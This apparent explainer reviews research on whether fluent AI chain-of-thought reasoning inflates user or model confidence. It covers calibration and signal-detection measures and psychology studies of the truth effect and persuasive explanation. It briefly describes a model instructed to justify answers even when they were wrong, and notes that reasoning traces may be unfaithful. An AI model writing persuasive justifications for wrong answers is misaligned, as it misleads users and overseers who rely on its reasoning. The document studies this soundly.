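# Does fluent chain-of-thought reasoning inflate confidence in AI conclusions?

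## What does it mean for reasoning to inflate confidence?

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. It often improves the answer, but psychologists and AI researchers have asked whether it also raises confidence more than it should. That confidence may be the model's own or that of an overseer, the person or AI system that decides whether to accept the model's output.

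Suppose a student asks an AI system for the average speed of a driver who covers 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. The system answers 45 km/h. The student gives this a 60% chance of being right, then reads the reasoning: the two legs have the same length, so they count equally; the average of 30 and 60 is 45; and 45 lies between the two speeds, as an average should. The student is now 85% sure. But the trip out takes two hours and the trip back takes one, so the driver covers 120 kilometres in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. Current models rarely get a problem this easy wrong, but the short example makes the mistake easy to follow. Every step reads smoothly, and the final check gives no reason to prefer 45 to the correct answer, because 40 also lies between 30 and 60.

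A model's confidence in its own answer can move the same way. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) describes a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answering a question whose true answer is 2 inches. The model answers 3 inches with or without reasoning. As its written reasoning converges on 3, the probability it assigns to that answer climbs sharply and ends higher than it was without reasoning.

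### What a user may see

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes the probability of each token from all the text before it. A chain of thought therefore becomes part of the input for the answer that follows. Users first got models to reason this way by asking them to think step by step. Developers now also train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, even when users don't ask for one. A model's reasoning budget is the amount of text it may write before it must answer.

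A reasoning trace is the full text of one chain of thought. Users may see the trace, a summary of it, or a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification that a model writes after the answer is fixed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares all three for answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose traces users can read. In one example, R1 solves an integral correctly. In the trace, R1 states a rule, checks whether it always holds, derives it again and only then computes the answer. The summary, written by the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, applies the rule and leaves out the checking. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanation. It was given R1's answer and told to explain why it was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

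Most users of the leading closed models never see a full trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. Instead, a different model writes a summary, and the newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google also appear to show summaries. An experiment on full traces therefore applies most directly to people who read the traces of open models, and to developers and automated monitors with access to the raw text. Even a full trace may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

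### Fluency, length, tone and truth

Fluent text is grammatical, coherent and easy to follow, whether or not it is true. Under the rubric in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), a factually wrong sentence can count as fluent if it reads smoothly, and so can a dense scientific abstract if it is grammatical and coherent.

Processing fluency, by contrast, is the ease a person feels when taking in information. It depends on the reader as much as on the text. A physicist may easily read an abstract that a historian finds impenetrable. Polished text is usually easy to read, but text from recent models may not be. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that psycholinguists associate with slow reading. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models they examined,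 including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used more rare word sequences than human writers did, and more inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living one. The study did not time readers, so it identifies a likely obstacle to easy reading but does not measure its effect.

Translation evaluators make a similar distinction, scoring adequacy (faithfulness to the source's meaning) separately from fluency in the target language. They do so because users are much less sensitive to a fluent translation that strays from its source than to a clumsy one, as Martindale and Carpuat found in earlier work recounted in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026).

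Fluency is also separate from length and tone. An argument of any length can read smoothly or haltingly, and can state its conclusion firmly or tentatively. Experiments seldom change only one of these properties. In the comparison by Palod and colleagues, replacing the trace with the summary shortens the text to under 250 words, removes the second thoughts and changes the writer. Adding a trace to a bare answer changes even more, because it also gives the reader steps to check. If trust rises, the cause may be fluency, length, tone, or the reader's discovery that the steps hold, which is a legitimate reason for trust. To isolate fluency, an experimenter has to keep the claims and the length constant and change only how easily the text reads.

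### Calibration and discrimination

These studies measure confidence in several ways. Stated confidence is a model's or person's reported estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely an answer is to be right. Answer-token probability is the probability a model assigns to the words of its final answer, given the preceding text. Many studies of readers record only whether the reader accepts the answer.

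Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive. Because averages can conceal errors that cancel, researchers often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort all N answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each:

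ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

The sum runs over the bins. For bin m, nₘ is the number of answers, accₘ is the share of them that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. Zero is the best possible value.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confidence to another 50, of which 40 are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so the simple difference between them shows no overconfidence. Its ECE is 0.20, because its confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second. Worse, the model is right less often when it reports more confidence.

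That last defect is a failure of discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence, or accept them more often, than wrong ones. A well-calibrated model can still lack this ability. If a model reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. A model can also discriminate perfectly and still be overconfident. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, and half its answers are wrong, its average confidence is 47 points higher than its accuracy.

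A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Welch and colleagues use a related score, the prediction rejection ratio. They discard answers starting with the least confident, measure how fast the error rate falls, and compare the result with a perfect ordering. A random order scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They prefer this to ECE because they care about systems that withhold doubtful answers, and these systems depend more on the order of their confidence scores than on the level.

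Ratings by readers have the same problem. Readers may rate bad decisions as highly plausible because good prose has fooled them, or because they give high marks to everything. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) therefore proposes an AUC-based measure of how well plausibility ratings separate valid decisions from invalid ones.

### Readiness to accept

When a reader simply accepts or rejects, signal detection theory separates how well the reader can tell right from wrong answers from how ready the reader is to say yes. The theory pictures every answer as producing some amount of apparent rightness in the reader's mind. Right answers produce more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reader accepts whatever falls above a threshold. Let H be the share of right answers that the reader accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts,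 also known as the false acceptance rate. In the standard form, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set out and which assumes curves of equal spread, the two quantities are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. When d' is 0, the reader cannot tell right conclusions from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to people who receive advice from an AI system. People with a negative c tend to take the advice, whether it is good or bad, and people with a positive c tend to refuse it.

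An invented example shows why the separation is useful. A reader sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without the reasoning, the reader accepts 60 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. The other two rows of the table show two possible effects of adding the reasoning.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Correct decisions | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
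|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 60 | 50 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 55% | 45% |
| Reasoning persuades | 75 | 65 | 0.29 | −0.53 | 55% | 46% |
| Reasoning informs | 75 | 50 | 0.67 | −0.34 | 62.5% | 40% |

In both of the lower rows, the reader accepts 15 more right answers, so a study that counted only those would show the same improvement in each. In the middle row, the reader also accepts 15 more wrong answers. Sensitivity barely changes there, but the threshold for accepting an answer drops. In the bottom row, the reader has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

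Accuracy alone can also mislead, since models that behave in opposite ways may score about the same. Dong and colleagues cite two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that score 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it most of the time.

Writers on trust in AI do not always distinguish the false acceptance rate from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shown in the last column of the table. Palod and colleagues report both, calling the first "misjudgment" and the second "false trust". False trust depends heavily on how good the AI system is. If the persuaded reader in the middle row judges 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, the reader accepts 675 right answers and 65 wrong ones. Only 9% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the reader accepts 65% of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues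 made half the answers in their study wrong because every reader appears to judge well when the system is nearly perfect.

Small samples can also mislead. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each condition, the rise in d' from 0.25 to 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.26, even if all the judgments are independent, so chance could plausibly produce it. A study that finds no change in d' may have been too small to detect one.

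### When higher confidence is unwarranted

An increase in confidence is unwarranted when it is as large for wrong answers as for right ones, or when it is larger than the increase in accuracy.

The first half of this test suits a reader who judges fixed answers. Reading the reasoning cannot make an answer more correct, so any benefit has to appear as a wider gap between the reader's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Welch and colleagues apply the same idea to models. They measure how much a model's confidence in its answer changes when the reasoning is present, average the change separately over right and wrong answers, and call the inflation "correctness-agnostic" if the two averages are about equal. When the data are acceptance rates, d' gives a fairer comparison than percentage points, because the same shift in threshold produces a smaller percentage-point change near the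 top of the scale. For example, a shift that raises acceptance from 50% to 64% would raise it from 90% to only 95%.

The second half applies to models whose reasoning changes the answer. Suppose a chain of thought raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and average stated confidence from 75% to 92%. The gain in accuracy justifies 10 points of the 17-point rise in confidence, but the other 7 increase overconfidence from 5 points to 12.

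Unwarranted confidence doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Berger and colleagues note that when an AI system is more accurate than its user, taking more of its advice improves the user's results. In the example with 900 right answers in 1,000, moving from the top row of the table to the middle one raises the share of correct decisions from 59% to 71%, although the reader is hardly any better at spotting errors. But telling the reader that the system is right nine times in ten could justify the same shift without showing any reasoning. And if the system's accuracy fell to one in ten on some harder kind of problem, a reader who had learned to accept well-written reasoning would still accept 65% of its wrong answers.

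## Does ease of reading make people believe and feel sure?

People tend to believe a statement more, and feel surer of their judgment, when the statement is easy to take in. Psychologists call the rise in belief the truth effect. They have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with single sentences of trivia, and the effect is typically modest.

### How ease could turn into belief

The usual explanation is that when readers judge whether a statement is true, they use how easy it is to process as a clue. A statement may be easy to process because the reader has seen it before, the print is clear, or the ideas fit with what the reader already knows. The reader feels this ease but often doesn't notice where it comes from.

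A person who wonders "Have I seen this before?" may take the same feeling of ease as a sign of familiarity, and a person who wonders "Do I know this?" may take it as a sign of knowledge. Any of these conclusions can be wrong, since clear print makes a sentence easy to read without making it truer, more familiar or better understood. Readers who realise that the print is making a text hard to read mostly stop treating the difficulty as evidence.

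If people have learned to connect ease with truth, training should be able to reverse the connection. Christian Unkelbach tested this in a 2007 experiment, which *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes. In a training phase, statements in high-contrast colours were false and those in low-contrast colours were true. Participants then rated repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones, the opposite of the normal result. This is hard to explain if repetition works only by making a statement more memorable. But when Silva and other researchers varied both contrast and repetition in the test, participants applied the reversed rule only to contrast and continued to trust repeated statements.

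Some psychologists put more weight on memory than on felt ease. In their referential theory, a statement seems true when it activates many related ideas in memory and those ideas fit together. Repetition strengthens the links between them. The two accounts are compatible, because well-connected ideas are also easy to process, but repetition may not make a statement seem true through felt ease alone.

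### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, first demonstrated the truth effect. In three sessions two weeks apart, they asked students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. Examples included "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and a statement that the capybara is the largest marsupial, which is false. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, and ratings of the others did not change.

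Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked a week later how true they were. The first repetition raised belief the most, and each further one raised it by less. In the first experiment, 51 people rated the statements they had seen an average of 4.49 on a six-point scale of truthfulness, and new statements 3.76.

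To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. They call the result *d*, or *g* when they correct for small samples. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies and found a *d* of 0.53 between repeated and new statements in the same test.

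The newest meta-analysis is larger, and its estimate of the effect is lower. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found fewer small studies with null results than expected, which suggests that some went unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated *g* at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance once they accounted for other features of the studies. So there is little evidence that repetition helps people tell true statements from false ones.

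### Clear print and clear meaning

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but also leaves a memory of it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) avoided this problem by showing each statement once and changing only its colour. Their 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the clear ones somewhat more often, a small effect (*d* = 0.13).

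Colour contrast changes perceptual fluency, which is how easily a reader can make out the text. Conceptual fluency is how easily a reader can grasp its meaning. Vogel and colleagues compared the two directly. Participants first rated how interesting some trivia statements were, then saw new statements mixed with paraphrases of the old ones, in either high or low contrast. A paraphrase repeats the meaning but changes most of the words, so it makes the content easier to process without making the words much easier to make out.

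In the first experiment, 132 participants rated truth on a six-point scale. Repeating the content raised their ratings by 0.43 points, from 4.09 to 4.52, while high contrast raised them by 0.10. In the second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards whether to judge its truth or its beauty. Repeating the content raised truth ratings by 0.82 points, and high contrast raised them by 0.24.

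In the same experiments, contrast changed ratings of beauty by a full point or more, so it was probably not too weak to matter. Repeated content had little or no effect on those ratings. People seem to use the kind of ease that is relevant to the question, and for truth that is mainly ease of understanding. Typeface and layout should therefore matter less to a reader of AI reasoning than familiar ideas and steps that seem to follow from one another.

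*The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) suggests that a claim could be easy to process without repetition if its ideas fit together. Its example is the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. The parts of this claim fit together for someone who vaguely recalls that condors are very large and that California has large birds of prey. They would clash if "sparrow hawk" replaced "condor". Vague knowledge makes the condor claim easier to accept, although it is not nearly enough to settle whether the claim is true. Stump and colleagues describe this explanation as speculative, and they did not vary how well the ideas fitted together.

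### Easier than what?

Ease of reading has most of its known effect on belief when a statement is easier or harder to read than those around it. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews experiments in which a statement in high or low contrast followed a series of others. People rated a clear statement as more likely to be true than a faint one only when its contrast differed from the rest of the series. In another experiment the paper describes, repetition also made statements more believable when new ones appeared among them, but not when the whole list consisted of repeats.

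Wänke and Hansen argue that people treat a change in how easily they process something as informative and pay less attention to a steady level of ease. The change can be from what came before or from what the reader expected. They don't claim that the level is irrelevant, and they point out that most experiments can't separate its effect from the effect of change, because raising the level is also a change.

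The results of Dechêne and colleagues fit this view. The truth effect was 0.53 when they compared repeated statements with new ones, but 0.39 when they compared them with the ratings the same statements had received the first time. Part of the larger effect probably arises because new statements seem less credible beside familiar ones. A better test would show one group only repeated statements and another group only new ones, but just five of the 366 effect sizes Ye and colleagues found came from such tests. Those five averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to tell whether the effect persists when people don't see both kinds of statement.

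For people who read a lot of AI text, polish may stop influencing belief if every answer is equally polished. A reader who compares a smooth answer with a clumsy one would be much more like the participants in these experiments.

### Feeling sure

Belief and confidence are different, since a person may be quite sure that a statement is false. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, suggested that ease raises both. They worried that the added confidence would stop people from looking for more information or questioning their first judgment.

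Stump and colleagues tested the effect on confidence more fully in 2024, with two data sets from the earlier work and one new experiment. The 247 participants, all students in Germany, first sorted trivia statements into topics such as geography and biology. Ten minutes later they saw 30 of these statements mixed with 30 new ones, judged each true or false, and rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 6 ("very certain"). A week later they did the same with different statements. Half the statements were true.

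The table shows how many points repetition added to confidence. The figures for statements judged true combine two estimates from Stump and colleagues' statistical model.

| Data set | All statements, 10 minutes | Judged true | Judged false | All statements, 1 week | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (97 people) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| B (75 people) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
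| C (75 people) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

New statements averaged about 3 on the scale, so a rise of 0.6 to 0.75 is substantial. After ten minutes, people felt surer even when they rejected a repeated statement. After a week, the overall rise was much smaller, and it had disappeared for rejected statements. The figures for all statements are the most reliable, because repetition also changes which statements people accept, which moves statements between the other columns.

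Whether a statement was true had no systematic influence on any of this. The added confidence was about as large for false statements as for true ones, so it was unwarranted. Repetition of this kind also doesn't improve accuracy when half the statements are true. It makes readers more willing to say "true" but leaves their ability to tell true statements from false ones about the same. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), which models how long people take to decide, also found that repetition made people readier to answer "true", and that it shortened reading time.

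However, we can't tell from the ratings how overconfident the students were, because "very certain" doesn't correspond to a specific percentage of right answers. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, make the same objection to medical studies in which doctors call themselves "somewhat confident".

### The fluent lecturer

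Ease can also mislead people about how much they have learned. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, showed students one of two short videos of an instructor explaining the same scientific idea. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember more than those who saw the halting one did, but they did not remember significantly more on the test.

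In a second experiment, the students could read a script of the lecture before the test. Those who had seen the fluent version rated the instructor more highly but again learned no more. They also spent about as long on the script as the others, so there was no clear sign that the fluent lecture made them study less.

These experiments used the same words in both videos, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but the videos differed in posture, eye contact and apparent preparation as well as flow of speech. They also measured people's confidence in their own memory, not their confidence that a claim is true. A reader who easily follows an AI's explanation may similarly feel that they could reproduce it, or that they have checked it, without being able to do either.

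Fraundorf and colleagues link the result to a wider pattern in which people often overestimate how well they will remember something they have just studied if it was easy to process. These predictions are still informative. In a meta-analysis that Fraundorf and colleagues cite, predictions made right after studying correlated with later performance at 0.42, and predictions made after a delay correlated at 0.75. If judgments about arguments follow the same pattern, which these studies did not test, readers would judge how well they have understood an argument more accurately if they waited first.

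### Does hard-to-read type make people think?

Text that is harder to read might make readers more careful. In *Overcoming intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three short problems that each invite a quick wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the problems in ordinary type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, faint italics.

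The result became famous but failed to replicate. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on the share of problems that people solved. It also found no benefit among people of higher or lower ability, or in different settings and formats. Hard-to-read type slightly slowed people down, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason.

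The failure concerns how hard people think, so it doesn't undermine the truth effect, which concerns what they believe. But it leaves developers with no good reason to expect that making AI reasoning harder to read would make readers more careful.

### From a sentence to a page of argument

Researchers usually choose trivia that participants are unlikely to know, so that participants have little besides a feeling to guide their answers. Someone reading a page of argument can also check a calculation, notice a missing case or compare a claim with something they know. Length also has an effect separate from ease of reading, because a longer argument contains more reasons.

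Ease appears to matter less when readers have better evidence. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an average effect of 0.41 for standard trivia statements but only 0.17 for news headlines. People are fairly good at judging headlines. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12). The two meta-analyses cover different experiments, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but truth seems to affect headline ratings several times as much as repetition does.

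Some readers of AI reasoning are more like the participants in the trivia experiments. A patient who reads a well-organised argument about a drug interaction may understand every sentence but be unable to check the premises. Ease of reading would probably influence that patient more than a pharmacist, although none of these experiments compared such readers. AI prose may not be easy for either of them to read, given the constructions that Clark and colleagues counted in it.

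An argument can also repeat its conclusion, for example by stating it at the start, after each step and again at the end. Vogel and colleagues' experiments with paraphrases show that a repeated idea gains credibility even in new words. In running text, though, readers may notice the repetition. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback, who placed the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief.

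How people first read a statement may affect how much repetition makes them believe it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, repetition had an effect of 0.42 on belief when people first saw the statements during an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting they were. The effect was only 0.10 when people first had to judge whether each statement was true. An overseer who checks whether each step is true may likewise be better protected than one who reads for the gist. However, those early judgments protected people against a later repetition of the same statement, which does not show that a critical reader is unaffected by how easy a sentence is to read the first time.

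## Does having more reasons make people surer without making them more accurate?

It often does. In several experiments, people grew more confident as they received more information, but their accuracy rose less, stayed the same or fell. Explaining why an answer might be right can also raise confidence in it, although the effect depends on what people explain and whether they look for reasons against the answer. A long chain of thought contains both information and explanation. Extra reasons, unlike clear print, can justify extra confidence, so these studies are useful mainly where they also measured accuracy.

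### More information about the same question

Stuart Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students the history of one real patient in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Between the first instalment and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%. Everyone judged the same patient, though, and the result might have been different if the later instalments had been more revealing.

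In *Additional information*, Collins recounts a study that found the same pattern among horse-race handicappers, who learn the results of their predictions quickly. They predicted races using increasing numbers of variables. With all 40, they were right 17% of the time, no more often than with fewer, but their confidence had risen above 30%. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) also found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy. They suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use extra information.

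Extra information can even make judgments worse. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score. Half also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, but it made participants less accurate because they relied less on the statistics and tended to favour familiar teams. When participants placed real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

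People can also distract themselves with details they think up. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants. People who predicted details of a game, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, became worse at predicting the winner. Kelly ruled out fatigue and inattention as causes.

### A little medical knowledge

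Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, tested whether a brief look at medical information makes people overconfident. They asked 86 American undergraduates to diagnose imaginary patients, choosing among four illnesses as new symptoms appeared in three stages. One group saw only the symptoms, another first studied a sheet of illnesses and their symptoms for five minutes, and a third could consult the sheet throughout.

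In the first experiment, overconfidence averaged about 33 points among students who had studied the sheet briefly, 16 among those who never saw it and 6 among those who kept it. The students who studied it briefly were also 9 points less accurate than either of the other groups. They were more overconfident than students who never saw the sheet, but more than half of that difference came from worse answers and only about 7 points came from higher confidence.

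In a second experiment, the same students diagnosed new patients and could stop whenever they liked. The groups no longer differed detectably in accuracy, but the brief readers were still the most overconfident. After seeing the first symptoms, they asked for more information in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

The study supports the concern that people with a little information can stop searching too soon. It doesn't clearly reproduce Oskamp's result, because overconfidence did not rise significantly with more symptoms. It also can't separate the effect of deeper knowledge from the effect of being able to look things up, since the third group had the sheet in front of them.

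### Information that teaches nothing

In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked 198 people to imagine having to land a small commuter plane because the pilot was incapacitated. Some first watched a silent video of pilots landing a plane, which lasted just under four minutes. It did not show what the pilots' hands were doing, and a retired airline pilot called it "100% useless" as instruction.

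People who had watched the video rated their confidence that they could land without dying at 38 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 for those who had not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.35 to 16.5, so the effect could be very small. Confidence that they could land as well as a pilot was 25 with the video and 16 without. An experienced airline pilot put the real chance of surviving at 10–15%, although a confidence rating is not quite the same as a probability.

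People who watched the video found a landing no easier to imagine than non-viewers did, contrary to what Jordan and colleagues had suspected. Both groups agreed that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise, so viewers had not simply concluded that the job was easy.

Unhelpful information doesn't always raise confidence. Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking without knowing*, showed 56 students a graph of blackjack odds that looked useful but was hard to apply. The students' average confidence in their answers about strategy went from 78% to 79%, a change that chance could explain. Another 59 students saw a chart comparing their own confidence with their accuracy, and their confidence fell from 78% to 72%. When both groups then played blackjack, the students who had seen the odds bet more, $67 a round against $57, and used the available hints less. The evidence for these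 differences is fairly weak, but they suggest that excess confidence can affect what people do as well as what they report.

### Explaining why an answer might be right

Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) covers experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be, or imagining that it was. Koehler argued that people do this by temporarily assuming the hypothesis is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for.

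For example, a doctor might explain how anaemia could cause a patient's tiredness. The doctor recalls that the patient is pale and eats little meat, and both facts fit. But an underactive thyroid can also cause tiredness and pallor. The evidence may fit that diagnosis just as well, but a doctor busy explaining anaemia may never consider it.

On Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it. Reading someone else's argument could have this effect if the reader temporarily assumes its conclusion is true.

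In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested what happens when people consider reasons against an answer as well as reasons for it. Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. They answered some questions normally, but for others they had to write down reasons before stating their confidence. The table compares each group's results without and with the writing task.

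| Reasons written | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options (68 people) | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One supporting the chosen answer (66 people) | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One against the chosen answer (55 people) | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One of each (68 people) | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

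Listing all the reasons removed most of the overconfidence. Writing a single reason against the chosen answer significantly improved calibration, but its small effect on average overconfidence could have been due to chance. Writing a single supporting reason changed nothing, which Koriat and colleagues took to mean that people think of supporting reasons anyway. Reasons against were harder to find. Eleven people assigned to write reasons against their answers wrote mostly supporting ones, and the table excludes these people.

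This result limits the claim that more reasons make people surer. Someone who has already thought of the reasons for an answer may gain no confidence from writing some of them down. The result may not apply to a reader who sees those reasons for the first time.

When participants listed every reason they could think of, their confidence correlated with the strength of the first reason for their chosen answer (0.66) but not with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Writing down objections seems to have lowered confidence in general, but people didn't use the strength of those objections to decide which answers to doubt.

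Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, suggested that having to list objections may reduce overconfidence because people take the request as a hint to lower their confidence. That would help on hard questions but cause underconfidence on easy ones, and it would not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment where people listed all their reasons, the discrimination score rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for better calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence for better discrimination.

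Readers may also be surer of an answer than the person who produced it. In an experiment from Koehler and Harvey's *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, some people identified countries and others judged their answers. The observers were significantly more confident in the answers than the people who had given them, though the gap was much smaller when the answers were dates of historical events. Observers may be more confident because producing an answer brings alternatives to mind, while a reader sees only the final answer.

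### Explaining how something works

Trying to explain something can also make people less sure that they understand it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. After writing detailed causal explanations of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for devices than for facts, such as the capitals of countries, or procedures, such as how to bake a cake.

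The usual account is that trying to explain something exposes gaps in people's knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found in three experiments that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of other things. So trying to explain may make people more modest about their knowledge in general, as well as revealing particular gaps.

This fits with Koehler's review, because the two lines of research ask people to do different things. Explaining why a hypothesis might be true takes only a plausible story, whereas someone explaining how a zip joins two strips of teeth has to supply each step and notices when one is missing. Reading a finished explanation doesn't require supplying any steps, so it may leave the illusion intact.

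### Irrelevant details

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether people notice when part of an explanation is irrelevant. They described real psychological findings and followed each with either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain areas, which added nothing to the logic. People without training in neuroscience rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to 3.

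Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 but hardly changed the ratings of good ones, which went from 0.86 to 0.90. The gap between them therefore shrank by more than half, from 1.59 points to 0.74. Students in a neuroscience course were also swayed, but experts were not.

Later experiments reproduced the effect and separated it from the effect of length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that people preferred both longer explanations and explanations with neuroscience, and that neither preference depended on the other. When people compared two explanations directly, they usually chose the better one, except when only the worse one contained neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, found a similar preference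 in other sciences. For example, people liked biological explanations more when they included irrelevant chemistry.

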